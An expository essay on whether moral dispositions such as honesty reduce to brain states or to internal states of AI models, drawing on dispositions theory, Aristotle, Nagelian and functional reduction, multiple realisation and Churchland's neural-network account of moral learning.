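# Whether moral dispositions can be reduced to brain states or to the internal states of AI systems

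## What moral dispositions and internal states are

A moral disposition, such as honesty or cruelty, is a stable tendency to notice, feel, judge and act in a morally significant way. To reduce a disposition to a state inside the agent is to show that it is nothing over and above that state. Some philosophers hold that a person's honesty is just a state of that person's brain. Others hold that it also consists in taking part in shared practices, such as a community's ways of giving one's word and settling accounts, which no single brain contains. The dispute now extends to AI models because researchers can read the numbers inside a running model and search them for traits such as honesty.

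When a shopkeeper gives correct change to a customer who is not counting, whether the act expresses honesty depends on why the shopkeeper does it. Velleman, writing on Kant's *Groundwork*, describes two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants to attract more customers. The other would like to shortchange people and holds back solely because morality forbids it, and Kant finds moral worth in this second shopkeeper's act. A third shopkeeper might give correct change with no thought of keeping any of it. All three act the same way, and their differences would show only if circumstances changed. For instance, if the shop became the only one in town, the shopkeeper who wanted more customers would lose his reason to count carefully.

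### Dispositions and their parts

Philosophers usually introduce dispositions with a fragile glass. Fragility has a triggering condition (something strikes the glass), a manifestation (the glass breaks) and an underlying state (the way its molecules bond), which together with the blow causes the breaking. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the underlying state the "causal basis" and points out that different fragile things may have different causal bases. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object does not seem to need to actually do anything to have its dispositions.

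Honesty is harder to analyze into a trigger and a manifestation than fragility is. Even "fragile" does not specify an exact trigger, since a fragile object may break when twisted or shaken as well as when struck. Honesty has many more triggers, such as a direct question, a miscounted bill, a tax form or a friend's bad poem, and its manifestations include both speaking up and keeping quiet. Philosophers call a disposition with several pairs of trigger and manifestation "multi-track".

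The simplest account of what it is to have a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

> An object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

A glass in a well-packed box is a counterexample. It would not break if something struck it through the packing, yet it seems as fragile as it was on the shelf, which is why someone packed it. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the breakage, while leaving the glass's molecular structure unchanged.

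Choi and Gundersen defend the analysis by replying that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing, and the matching conditional is true. Lewis suspects that this may differ only in wording from saying that the packing masks the disposition. For honesty, though, it matters a good deal which obstacles the triggering condition rules out. A stroke that scrambles a witness's speech masks her honesty, and nobody would call her a liar. A bribe doesn't mask honesty, because turning down bribes is a large part of being honest. A threat to her children falls somewhere in between. Adding "other things being equal" to the conditional does not obviously help. Critics object that, unless someone spells the phrase out, the analysis amounts to the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't, and by that standard everyone is honest.

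Lewis rebuilt the analysis around the underlying state. On his version, roughly, a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis was addressing a different counterexample, the "finkish" disposition, which vanishes as soon as anything tests it. For example, a sorcerer might stand ready to toughen a fragile glass the moment something strikes it. The glass would survive, but only because it would lose B. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that masking is still a problem for this version. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and still does not break.

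Lewis defends the requirement that B be intrinsic with the case of Willie, a weak pacifist whose big brother is strong and willing to fight. The brother hurts anyone who bothers Willie. Lewis grants that this makes Willie dangerous to bother, but he attributes the disposition to the brother rather than to Willie, because its causal basis is in the brother. If all dispositions work like this, a person's honesty has to rest on something inside that person. Choi and Gundersen's reply implies that not all of them do, since on their view a packer can remove a disposition from a glass without altering the glass.

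Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable share of the possible cases of C. Unlike a plain conditional, this allows one glass to be more fragile than another, and one person to be more honest than another. It also allows an honest person to lie occasionally. But there are infinitely many possible cases, some matter more than others, and it is hard to see how anyone could weigh them without being arbitrary.

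### Honesty as a state of character

A glass shows that it is fragile by breaking, but giving the right change is not enough to show that a person is honest. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reaches his account of virtue by elimination. He says the soul contains passions such as fear and anger, faculties that make us capable of feeling them, and states of character, by which we stand well or badly towards them. He concludes that virtues are states of character, because we praise and blame people for their virtues and vices but not simply for feeling angry or being able to. Translators have often rendered *hexis*, his word for such a state, as "habit" or "disposition". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* uses "active condition" instead, on the ground that a hexis is a state in which something must actively hold itself, and that even "disposition" sounds too passive.

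Aristotle thought that a person acts justly only if they do what a just person would do, act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. A shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers does not meet these conditions, because he does not choose the act for its own sake. Neither does someone who gives correct change on a generous whim, because the act does not come from a firm character. For Aristotle, virtue also includes feeling fear, anger or pity at the right times, towards the right people and with the right motive.

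The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes what honesty involves. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong, though perhaps not always decisive, reason against making a statement. She can be honest without being tactless. She chooses honest friends and colleagues where she can, is not amused by certain stories of trickery, and is distressed when people close to her deceive someone. Because the trait involves so much, it would be reckless to attribute it to anyone based on one act, or even several similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them.

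Aristotle wrote little about honesty in this broad sense. His chapter on truthfulness is mostly about how people present themselves, with boasting on one side and mock modesty on the other, and he treats keeping agreements as a matter of justice. But two of his remarks in that chapter also apply to honesty in the broad sense. The first is that a person who is truthful when nothing is at stake will be even more truthful when something is. The second is that a person is a boaster because of his purpose, not his capacity. Nearly everyone can exaggerate, so discovering that a person or an AI model can lie is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

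Miller (2020), in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, argues that self-interested motives for telling the truth are incompatible with honest motivation, but that honesty does not require any one particular motive. Care for the other person or a sense of fairness may be enough. Miller also quotes Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, on people who see a stranger drop a full purse. In Hursthouse's view, someone who returns it only after conquering a strong temptation to keep it is less than thoroughly honest, and morally inferior to someone who hurries to return it without a thought of keeping it. Virtue ethicists call the person who wins such a struggle "continent". Kant's reluctant shopkeeper looks like a case of continence, so Kantians and virtue ethicists admire different people here. But virtue ethicists grant that returning the purse is especially admirable if it is hard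 because the finder is very poor, and not because she is tempted by what belongs to others.

Agents with the same record can also differ in what they notice. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, translates Aristotle's hexis into the vocabulary of AI research and writes an agent's act as

> a = π(x, ĉ)

where x is the agent's internal state, ĉ is the agent's own estimate of the situation, and π is the policy that turns the two into an act. Two agents may share the same policy and still differ in how accurately they read a situation, for instance in whether they see that a true statement will mislead this particular listener. Whenever their errors happen to coincide, nothing in their behaviour gives the difference away.

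### Neural states and activations

An internal state is a state of one agent considered by itself. In a person, the relevant states are patterns of activity across large numbers of neurons at a given time, together with the connections among those neurons, which change more slowly. Neuroscientists reconstruct the activity from recordings of many cells or, in less detail, from changes in blood flow measured by a brain scanner.

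A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives, and this new list is the layer's activation for that input. The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training but not during ordinary use. Anyone with access to the model can record its activations exactly, but nobody can record the activity of a whole human brain that precisely. Similar patterns in a brain and a model would not make their states identical. Zare notes that two systems can be organised in the same way but differ in material, history and connection to a body.

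Aristotle observed that a person can possess virtue while asleep. If honesty is a neural state, then, it is more plausibly something lasting, such as a pattern of connections, than the burst of activity that the pattern makes likely when the person answers truthfully. The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose weights persist but whose activations last only while it processes text. An activation that regularly precedes truthful answers would look more like an exercise of honesty than the disposition itself.

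Some AI systems also keep part of their state outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes "language agents", which combine a language model with a program that stores the agent's observations, plans and goals as written sentences. In one simulated town, an agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. Rewriting that description could change what the agent tends to do without changing any of the network's weights. The internal state of such an agent therefore has to include the stored text.

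### Supervenience and practices

Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another kind when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. Many philosophers think that the mind supervenes on the physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example that a person's mental characteristics cannot differ without some difference in physical ones. Being a forgery, however, does not supervene on what a canvas is made of, because it also depends on the canvas's history. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, a perfect forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment, but the copy is still a forgery, because El Greco did not paint it.

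Could two agents have exactly the same internal states and yet differ in honesty, because their histories or surroundings differ? If so, honesty would not be an internal state alone. If not, honesty would supervene on internal states, but reducing it to them would still need a further argument, because supervenience is only a pattern in which properties vary together. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, records that philosophers have worried for decades that such a pattern may merely indicate that one thing determines another, without itself being the determining relation.

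The surroundings that matter most in this debate are practices. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a socially established cooperative activity with its own goods and standards for doing it well. In chess, for example, pushing a piece of wood across a board can be a good move or a cheat only within the game. It is debatable whether shopkeeping is a practice in this full sense, but giving correct change does depend on prices and a currency that many people maintain together.

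### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether morality "comes down to the brain" may be asking whether a person's honesty is nothing more than a state of that person. They may instead be asking about moral properties such as goodness and wrongness, and whether an act's wrongness is just a natural fact about it, such as its causing suffering. Or they may want to know whether brain science can justify a norm, so that a finding about neurons would give people a reason to keep their promises.

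Whether moral dispositions, moral properties and norms can be reduced are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Many philosophers, following R. M. Hare, accept that two actions cannot differ ethically without also differing in some natural respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who embezzles. But the natural facts that bear on the embezzlement include whose money it was, which is not a fact about the manager's brain. A philosopher could also identify cruelty with a neural state and still deny that its badness is a natural property. Zare similarly distinguishes two senses of "character", the architecture that makes stable dispositions possible and the standard by which people judge them. An AI system could have the architecture and organise itself around indefensible ends. Similarly, a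 full explanation of why people favour their relatives would leave open whether they ought to.

The subject here is the disposition, but the question about goodness still has some bearing on it, because calling honesty a virtue already implies that the honest person responds well.

### The main positions

What may be called the identity view holds that a disposition is the internal state itself. D. M. Armstrong held this about dispositions in general, so that a glass's fragility is its molecular bonding. The view makes causal explanation straightforward, because the honesty that explains a truthful answer is the state that produced it. Its drawback, as Lewis points out, is that what looks like one disposition turns out to be different properties in different things. Honesty in a person and honesty in a language model would share a name and perhaps little else, and the same could be true of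 honesty in two people.

The role view avoids this by identifying the disposition with a causal role that the state fills. On this view, being honest means having some state or other that produces honest perception, feeling, choice and action in the right circumstances. Elizabeth Prior and her colleagues defended the general version, on which fragility is the property of having some suitable causal basis, so all fragile things share one property. But the underlying state seems to do all the causing, which leaves the disposition causing nothing. Lewis, who would side with Prior if forced to choose, suggests that having the state and having the disposition may be the same event, though he admits that the metaphysics is contentious. Theories of belief divide similarly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish accounts on which a belief is a set of dispositions, whatever the internal structure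 behind them, from accounts that require particular representations inside the believer.

Defenders of the practice view accept that honesty depends on an internal state, but they hold that it also consists in having certain relations to a practice, much as being a genuine El Greco consists partly in a relation to El Greco. They must either reject Lewis's principle that dispositions are intrinsic or say that honesty is not a disposition in his sense. Noller, whose work Zare discusses, takes a related view of AI, placing virtue in "extended moral ecologies" rather than in the artificial system.

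Sceptics hold that there is no stable disposition to reduce. For humans, their main support is evidence that situations shape conduct. Miller concludes from experiments on cheating that most people are probably not virtuously honest, but this is a weaker claim than the sceptics'. People who lack honesty may still have another stable trait, such as a tendency to cheat only to the extent that they can still think of themselves as honest. For language models, Zare cites Kovač and colleagues (2024), who found that the values that models express across simulated contexts become less stable as conversations grow longer. A sceptic can accept that some internal state explains each truthful answer and deny only that the same tendency persists across conversations or temptations.

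## Deciding what would count as a reduction

Whether honesty reduces to an internal state depends partly on what counts as a reduction, and philosophers disagree about that. Their best-known standards come from physics and the philosophy of mind, and a finding about honesty could meet one but not another.

### Deriving one theory from another

Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), treats reduction as a kind of explanation. One science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's theory. Often the science to be reduced uses terms that the other lacks, and then Nagel sets two conditions. Connectability requires assumptions that link each missing term to something in the more basic theory. Derivability requires that the laws follow from the theory once those links are in place. Philosophers call the links "bridge laws". In the textbook version that *Marrying the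 merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out, they have this form:

> For every x, x is F if and only if x is P

where F is a term of the science to be reduced and P is a term of the more basic one.

Nagel's main example is the temperature of a gas. Imagine N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed v bounces back and passes momentum 2mv to the wall. It hits the same wall again after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. Adding up all the molecules, dividing by the area of the wall and assuming that the molecules move equally in all three directions gives

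> pV = (2/3)NE

where p is the pressure, V is the volume and E is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. Experiments on gases had already led to a law of similar shape:

> pV = NkT

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The word "temperature" does not occur in the mechanical assumptions, so mechanics alone cannot yield the gas law. The derivation needs a bridge law, E = (3/2)kT. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. With the bridge law added, the gas law follows.

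Nagel asks whether a link such as the one between temperature and mean molecular energy is true because of what the words mean, by convention, or as a matter of fact. He rules out meaning, since people who say that milk is at 10 degrees are usually not talking about molecules. The link can be a convention in one presentation of the theory and a factual hypothesis in another. It can be a factual hypothesis if physicists can work out the molecular energy from something other than temperature, such as the gas's viscosity. Redefining "temperature" as mean molecular energy would only change the subject, because the gas law was about temperature in the old sense. Using the word "honesty" for a pattern of brain activity would change the subject in the same way.

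The well-known link between temperature and molecular energy is also narrower than it seems. Needham (2006) points out in *Om vatten och reduktion* that, even in the simple gas Nagel discusses, a mean kinetic energy is necessary but not sufficient for a temperature. The gas must also be in equilibrium, with its energy spread over the molecules in a particular statistical distribution. If half the molecules were moving fast and the other half were nearly still, the gas would have a mean kinetic energy but no single temperature.

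Outside gases the equation can fail altogether. An oven with hot walls and no air in it still contains radiation, and the radiation has a temperature, which physicists can read from its spectrum. There are no molecules in it to average over. In certain crystals the atomic nuclei behave like small magnets, or "spins", which trade energy with one another much faster than with the rest of the crystal, so for a while the spins have a temperature of their own. Experimenters can push more than half of them into the higher-energy orientation, which gives the spins a negative absolute temperature, and no kinetic energy is negative. A more general definition covers all these cases:

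> 1/T = dS/dE

Here E is the system's total energy and S is its entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state. Temperature is therefore, in general, a relation between energy and entropy. Mean kinetic energy determines it in an ordinary gas, though other properties do so in other systems.

Reducing honesty in Nagel's way would first require laws about honesty. Candidates such as "honest people who realise that a remark will mislead usually withhold or correct it" are vague, and Nagel wants explicit statements whose terms have settled meanings, though he admits that few active sciences fully provide them. The reduction would also require a bridge law, for instance that a person is honest if and only if their brain is in state P. If P guaranteed honesty but some honest people lacked it, the laws might no longer hold with "P" in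 place of "honest". Nagel adds that, for a factual link, it must be possible in principle to get independent evidence for each side. If we can tell whether a brain is in state P only by finding out whether the person is honest, the bridge law is just a convention.

Even a complete reduction of Nagel's kind might leave the main question open. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) objects that Nagel's model assumes the bridge laws when it needs to explain them. For example, it doesn't explain why a particular brain state goes with pain and not with an itch. Kim also points out that many dualists could accept such a reduction. A dualist might hold that God made minds and bodies so that their states always match but never interact. Likewise, someone who thinks that honesty is partly social could accept that all and only honest people have state P, and explain the match by an upbringing that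 produces both honesty and state P.

### Discovering an identity

An identity would close that gap, because a thing cannot merely accompany itself. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place proposed that consciousness is a brain process in the same way that lightning is a motion of electric charges. He thought his critics had confused two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, whereas someone has to look at the table to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true. Similarly, lightning is an electric discharge even though the word "lightning" doesn't mean "electric discharge", since people talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing anything about electricity.

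A reliable correlation between two sets of observations doesn't show that they are observations of the same thing. Tide levels correlate with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a record of tide levels is a record of the moon. Place argues that two sets of observations are of the same event when the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, directly explain the everyday ones. Lightning meets this test because charge moving through the air produces the kind of light that makes people report a flash. The moon affects tide readings only indirectly, through its effect on the water.

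Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, made the claim stricter by arguing that sensations are brain processes in the sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5. He concluded that sensations are nothing over and above brain processes. He thought it was wrong to call the two correlated, because a thing can't be correlated with itself. Detectives correlate footprints with burglars, but not a burglar with himself. Smart did not claim that statements about sensations could be translated into statements about brains. Similarly, a nation is nothing over and above its citizens, yet many statements about nations make no sense as statements about citizens.

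Place and Smart held that these identities could have turned out false. Saul Kripke later argued that such an identity, if true, could not have been false. If Kripke is right, a critic could refute the claim that honesty is brain state P by describing a coherent situation, even a merely possible one, in which someone is in P and is not honest. *Reductionism in Ethics* concludes that reduction must involve something more than identity, because identity runs in both directions and reduction runs in only one. With lightning, the extra part is presumably that the charges explain the flash and not the reverse.

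Place would probably not have applied his proposal to honesty. He thought that believing, wanting and intending were dispositions to behave, and he kept the identity claim for sensations, mental images and the like. Armstrong's identity view of dispositions extends the standard to cases like honesty. It would require a brain state that directly explains what people observe when they judge someone honest, such as her pointing out that the waiter undercharged her. If a study found that honest people show less activity than others in some reward-related region when they could cheat for money, the lower activity might be part of their honesty, or it might result from years of not cheating or reflect a comfortable income. In the last two cases it would be only a correlate of honesty, as the moon is of the tide, and more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

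### Finding what fills a role

Place and Smart offered their identities as reasonable hypotheses, and Smart's main reason was simplicity. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, argues that an identity can instead follow by logic from a definition and a discovery:

By definition, mental state M is whatever fills causal role R. Physiologists find that neural state N fills causal role R. So mental state M is neural state N.

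Lewis compares this to a detective who says that X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body, and tells a long story about what each of them did. The listeners know about X, Y and Z only from this story. If they then learn that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, they have nothing left to decide about who X, Y and Z are. For mental states, the story consists of the platitudes everyone knows about what causes those states and what they cause. The story can contain small errors. If the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, and Peacock actually went up at 11:37, Y is still Peacock. Likewise, a few false platitudes about honesty would not prevent a reduction, although a largely false set would.

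Kim turns this into a procedure with three steps and illustrates it with genes. Scientists first describe a gene by its causal work, which is to pass on characteristics from parents to offspring. They next find what does this work, namely DNA. Then they explain how DNA does it. Nobody needs a bridge law, since anything that does the work has the property by definition. For honesty, the first step might produce something like this:

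Being honest means having some state that typically comes from upbringing and repeated choice, and that leads an agent to notice when a statement would deceive, treat this as a strong reason not to make it, and act on that reason even when doing so has drawbacks.

Kim acknowledges that someone has to decide which of a property's known causes and effects define it and which are just further facts about it, and that the boundary is vague. If the definition requires a state of the agent's brain, it rules out the practice view from the start. If it requires only "some state", what fills the role could include other people, or a currency. Kim also notes that defining a property by its role makes the property relational, even if what fills the role is entirely inside one thing. On the role view, then, an honest person could have an internal state that fills the whole causal role and still be honest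 partly because of how that state connects to things around her.

The definition above has another problem, which is that "deceive" may already be a moral word. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, have a method for dealing with this. They are concerned with moral properties such as rightness, and they hold that moral terms get their meaning from "folk morality", the network of beliefs in which ordinary people use them. Some of these beliefs run from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, for example that killing is typically wrong. Others connect moral terms with one another, such as the belief that the best option is always permissible. A third group connects moral beliefs with conduct, for instance that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Jackson and Pettit write the whole network as one long sentence, T, and replace every moral term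 in it with a variable. They can then define rightness without using any moral words:

> y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ to xₙ that stand to one another as T requires, and y has the one that takes the place of "right".

People disagree about morality, so Jackson and Pettit suggest using the "mature" folk morality that people would reach after removing the inconsistencies.

For honesty, the method would define deception, fairness and ownership together with the trait that responds to them. But van Roojen, in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, objects that someone could believe that an option has the property that fills the rightness role and still feel no inclination to choose it. Jackson and Pettit reply that there is more than one way to believe this, and that one way is merely intellectual. So a state that represents whether a statement is deceptive fills only part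 of the role of honesty, because a skilled con artist needs that state too.

A reduction can also meet this standard without identifying a moral disposition with an internal state. *Reductionism in Ethics* describes reductions in which moral properties depend on the attitudes or practices of some group, such as the rules that rational people would agree to. A philosopher could therefore reduce honesty to non-moral facts and still deny that it is an internal state, because many of those facts would be about a community.

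### From smooth reduction to elimination

The standards so far describe successful reductions. Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, arrange cases from the history of science along a range from smooth reduction to elimination. Near the smooth end, Newton could deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from his own, given only that planets are tiny compared with the sun. In the middle, Einstein's special relativity yields laws that are experimentally indistinguishable from Newton's for slow-moving bodies. Newton's laws survived as an approximation, but he was wrong to treat length and mass as properties that a body has in itself, because in relativity they are relative to a frame of reference. Reduction on this view comes in degrees, and *Collapse of the New Wave* quotes Paul Churchland's remark that it may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between".

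Caloric is at the far end, where scientists discard the old idea altogether. Many scientists in the eighteenth century thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies into cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. This explained quite a lot, including why a hot poker warms a bucket of water. But friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, as Count Rumford noticed in the 1790s while boring cannon, and it is hard to see how a piece of metal could hold an endless supply of fluid. When physicists came to explain heat by the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric did not exist, rather than that it was molecular motion. They kept the idea of temperature, so a single advance can vindicate one everyday or scientific idea and eliminate a related one.

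Honesty could divide in the same way. The Churchlands suggest that neuroscientists may one day replace "belief" and "the will" with a quite different account of how brains store information and start actions. Similarly, they might find that nothing inside people fills the role of honesty even approximately, and that what looks like one trait is a collection of separate habits about money, compliments and tax forms. That would support the sceptics, but a messy fit alone would not, since the Churchlands count messy fits as reductions too.

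A failed reduction does not have to end in elimination. Nineteenth-century physicists expected to explain electromagnetism by the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether. They failed because there is no aether, but electromagnetic theory survived as a fundamental theory. Astronomers then also hoped to explain starlight by chemistry or mechanics, but those sources could have kept a star burning for only a few tens of millions of years, and geologists had evidence that the Earth was much older. Nuclear physics later supplied the explanation. If honesty does not reduce to brain states, it may be irreducible, like electromagnetism, or it may, like starlight, reduce to something else, perhaps something broader than the brain, such as a brain together with the practices in which its owner grew up.

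### One disposition, many underlying states

Temperature has a different physical basis in a gas than in a crystal's spins. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam used the same kind of possibility, known as multiple realisation, against the identity theory. A person and an octopus can presumably both feel pain, although their brains are very different. If pain is a physical state, as the identity theory holds, every creature in pain must share that state, however its brain evolved. Putnam thought this very unlikely. According to *Kim's Functionalism*, the possibility of multiple realisation led philosophers to abandon the old identity theory and gave rise to functionalism, which identifies mental states by their roles.

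Computers supplied another example. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* quotes Alan Turing's observation that Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine was not electrical but was in a sense equivalent to any digital computer. Turing inferred that electricity could not matter to the theory of computation, even though brains and modern computers both use it.

Jerry Fodor directed the argument at Nagel's bridge laws in *Special Sciences* (1974). People can pay with coins, banknotes or a signed cheque, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. Someone could list all the physical forms of payment and join them with "or", but Fodor denied that such a list picks out a kind of thing that figures in physical laws. If it doesn't, the bridge statement linking payment to the list is not a law, and using it to derive economics from physics does not reduce economics to physics.

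The usual reply is that reductions can hold for one kind of system at a time. Lewis allows in a footnote that different neural states might fill the same role in different species, or in different people. Kim's second step likewise lets researchers look for the state that fills the role in one species or type of structure. Kim thinks the arguments of Putnam and Fodor miss the real issue, since his model does not require the same state in every system. The history of temperature supports this reply, because physicists kept the account of temperature in gases after they found that it did not apply to radiation.

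But the narrower a local reduction is, the less it explains. If honesty were one neural state in Anna and an unrelated one in Ben, a complete account of Anna's brain would not help predict what Ben will do with a lost wallet. It would also leave out what makes them both honest. We can say what temperature in a gas has in common with temperature in a crystal, because the relation between energy and entropy is the same in both. A local reduction of honesty needs a similar common feature. On the role view, this is the causal role, and on the practice view, it is a shared relation to a practice.

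Suppose that a human and an AI model could both be honest. The model has no neurons, so honesty in general could not be a neural state, though honesty in humans still might be. Someone could reply that only creatures with brains can be honest, but if their only reason is that they have decided to use the word "honest" for a brain state, this is the kind of redefinition that Nagel rejected. The human and the model might share some more abstract computational organisation, as Turing thought very different machines can. Honesty could then be one computational state with two physical forms, and we might learn something about people by studying models. How likely this is depends on evidence about brains and models, since the argument from multiple realisation shows only that honest humans and honest models need not share anything physical.

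The argument also gives less support to the practice view than it may appear to. Fodor's example combines two features of money: it can be made of many materials, and it is money only if people accept it, so even a perfect forgery of a banknote is not legal tender. Multiple realisation concerns only the variety of materials. A computation can run on many kinds of hardware whether or not anyone accepts it. Honesty might therefore be internal to both people and models even if its underlying states differ between them.

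### Four tests

The standards ask for different things, but the evidence and arguments that bear on them fall under four questions:

1. Tracking: does the state track the disposition?
2. Intervention: does changing the state change the disposition?
3. Surroundings: does the state suffice for the disposition whatever the surroundings?
4. Correctness: does the state settle which acts count as correct?

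A bridge law requires a state that tracks the disposition. For honesty, the state should be present in honest agents and absent from dishonest ones, even when they face new temptations. A signal that separates true answers from lies in one experiment might reflect nervousness or the effort of inventing a story. It would then give the wrong result for a calm liar or a nervous person telling the truth.

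The intervention test helps to rule out such by-products. *Structuralist Contributions* argues that in molecular and cellular cognition, the branch of neuroscience that studies the mind through cells and molecules, scientists' own idea of reduction fits an "intervene and track" model better than any relation between theories. For honesty, though, it matters what else an intervention changes. A drug that slurs a witness's speech hides her honesty without changing it. To be convincing, an intervention would have to make someone more or less honest in many different situations, with little effect on her memory or intelligence. Even then, it might act on a cause of honesty rather than on honesty itself, just as moving the moon would change the tides by acting on one of their causes.

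Honesty passes the surroundings test if it supervenes on internal states. Kim formulates a principle that systems with the same complete microscopic structure share all their other properties. Such a principle is plausible for a thing's mass or fragility, but not for being a genuine El Greco. If honesty is a disposition in Lewis's sense, his claim that dispositions are intrinsic implies that honesty passes the test, so anyone who relies on that claim here assumes the result. Brain scans and recordings of activations can't show whether honesty passes either, because two agents with the same internal states would produce the same data whether or not they were equally honest.

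The correctness test arises because honest people have to get things right reasonably often. A shopkeeper's internal state may determine which coins she hands over and which coins she believes she owes, but whether she gives the right change depends on the price and on what the coins are worth. There may also be no simple rule for a state to encode. Jackson identifies ethical properties with properties that non-moral words can in principle describe, but *Naturalism and Normativity* reports that he concedes the ethical cases might show no pattern when described in those words.

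Strict identity requires a state to pass the tracking, intervention and surroundings tests. The role view is compatible with a state failing the surroundings test, provided that the role includes the relevant surroundings. A state that passed only the first two tests would be the underlying state that produces a person's honest acts, but her honesty would also depend on something outside her.

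## Looking for moral dispositions in the brain

To test whether some brain state tracks honesty, researchers need an idea of what kind of state to look for. The most detailed proposal is Paul Churchland's, from 1998. He had already used artificial neural networks to explain how scientists learn to recognise things, and he extended that account to moral knowledge, virtue and character. Most brain scans of people making moral judgements came later, and they bear on some parts of his theory much more than on others.

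### From synapses to character

The theory begins with synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Each synapse strengthens or weakens the signal that passes through it, and its "weight" is a measure of how much. In the simplest models, a neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activity that reaches it:

> a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the neurons that feed into it, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the connections, and f is a function that keeps the result within limits. Learning changes the weights. Churchland claims that everything a person has learned, including about morals, is stored in the weights of about 100 trillion synapses.

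A group of neurons' response to something can be described by a list of activity levels, one for each neuron. These levels work like coordinates, so each response is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *Rules* (2015), Paul Churchland illustrates this with a small network that reads emotions from pictures of faces. Its 4,096 input cells each connect to 80 cells in a middle layer, which turns every face into a point in an 80-dimensional space. Before training, these points are noise. Training changes the weights of the connections until happy faces land close together and far from angry ones. Churchland calls the location of a typical happy face a prototype.

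He suggests that moral learning works the same way. Through repeated examples and corrections, a child's brain comes to separate situations that matter morally from those that don't, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then kinds of bad act such as lying, betraying and stealing. Similar vices lie near one another in the space. To perceive an act as a lie is to have a pattern of activity close enough to the prototype for lying.

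An invented example with only two neurons shows how this works. Suppose that an observer has learned a prototype for lying at (0.9, 0.2) and one for keeping a confidence at (0.3, 0.8). Dana asks Sam whether their manager is leaving. Sam knows that she is, but says he has no idea. The observer's two neurons respond with (0.7, 0.4). The distance from this point to a prototype at (p₁, p₂) is

> d = √((0.7 − p₁)² + (0.4 − p₂)²)

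which is 0.28 for lying and 0.57 for keeping a confidence, so the observer sees a lie. Then the observer learns that the manager had told Sam in confidence, and the response shifts.

| What the observer knows | Response | Distance from "lying" | Distance from "keeping a confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam denied knowing | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Sam denied knowing, and had promised to keep quiet | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.64 | 0.22 |

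If the observer now sees someone keeping a confidence and has a response of (0.6, 0.5), that response is equally far from both prototypes. This is roughly how Churchland understands a morally ambiguous situation. He thinks people who argue about such a case are mostly pointing out similarities to push each other's responses towards one prototype or another, and are seldom deducing anything from rules.

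Perception then has to lead to action. Churchland imagines a child at school who sees Johnny stealthily trying to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. The child sees a theft and tells Johnny off within a second, because further well-trained connections link the interpretation to the muscles. On this account, virtues are skills of perceiving, reflecting and acting in social life, and a person's character is their profile of such skills. Churchland is therefore scornful of sudden conversions, which he thinks can at most begin the decades of practice that character takes.

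### How reductive the theory is

Churchland writes in *Rules* that a configuration of synaptic weights "literally constitutes" a person's moral wisdom, and that correcting a person's character requires reconfiguring their synapses. This sounds like the identity view, with the weights as the lasting state that explains each honest act. In 1998, however, he made several concessions, some larger than others.

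He denied that he was proposing an "imperialistic takeover of the moral by the neural". A complete theory of the brain would explain how astronomers come to understand stars, but it would not be a theory of stars. For the same reason, it would not be a theory of justice. This concession is only about norms, so someone can accept it and still hold that each person's honesty is nothing but a state of that person's brain.

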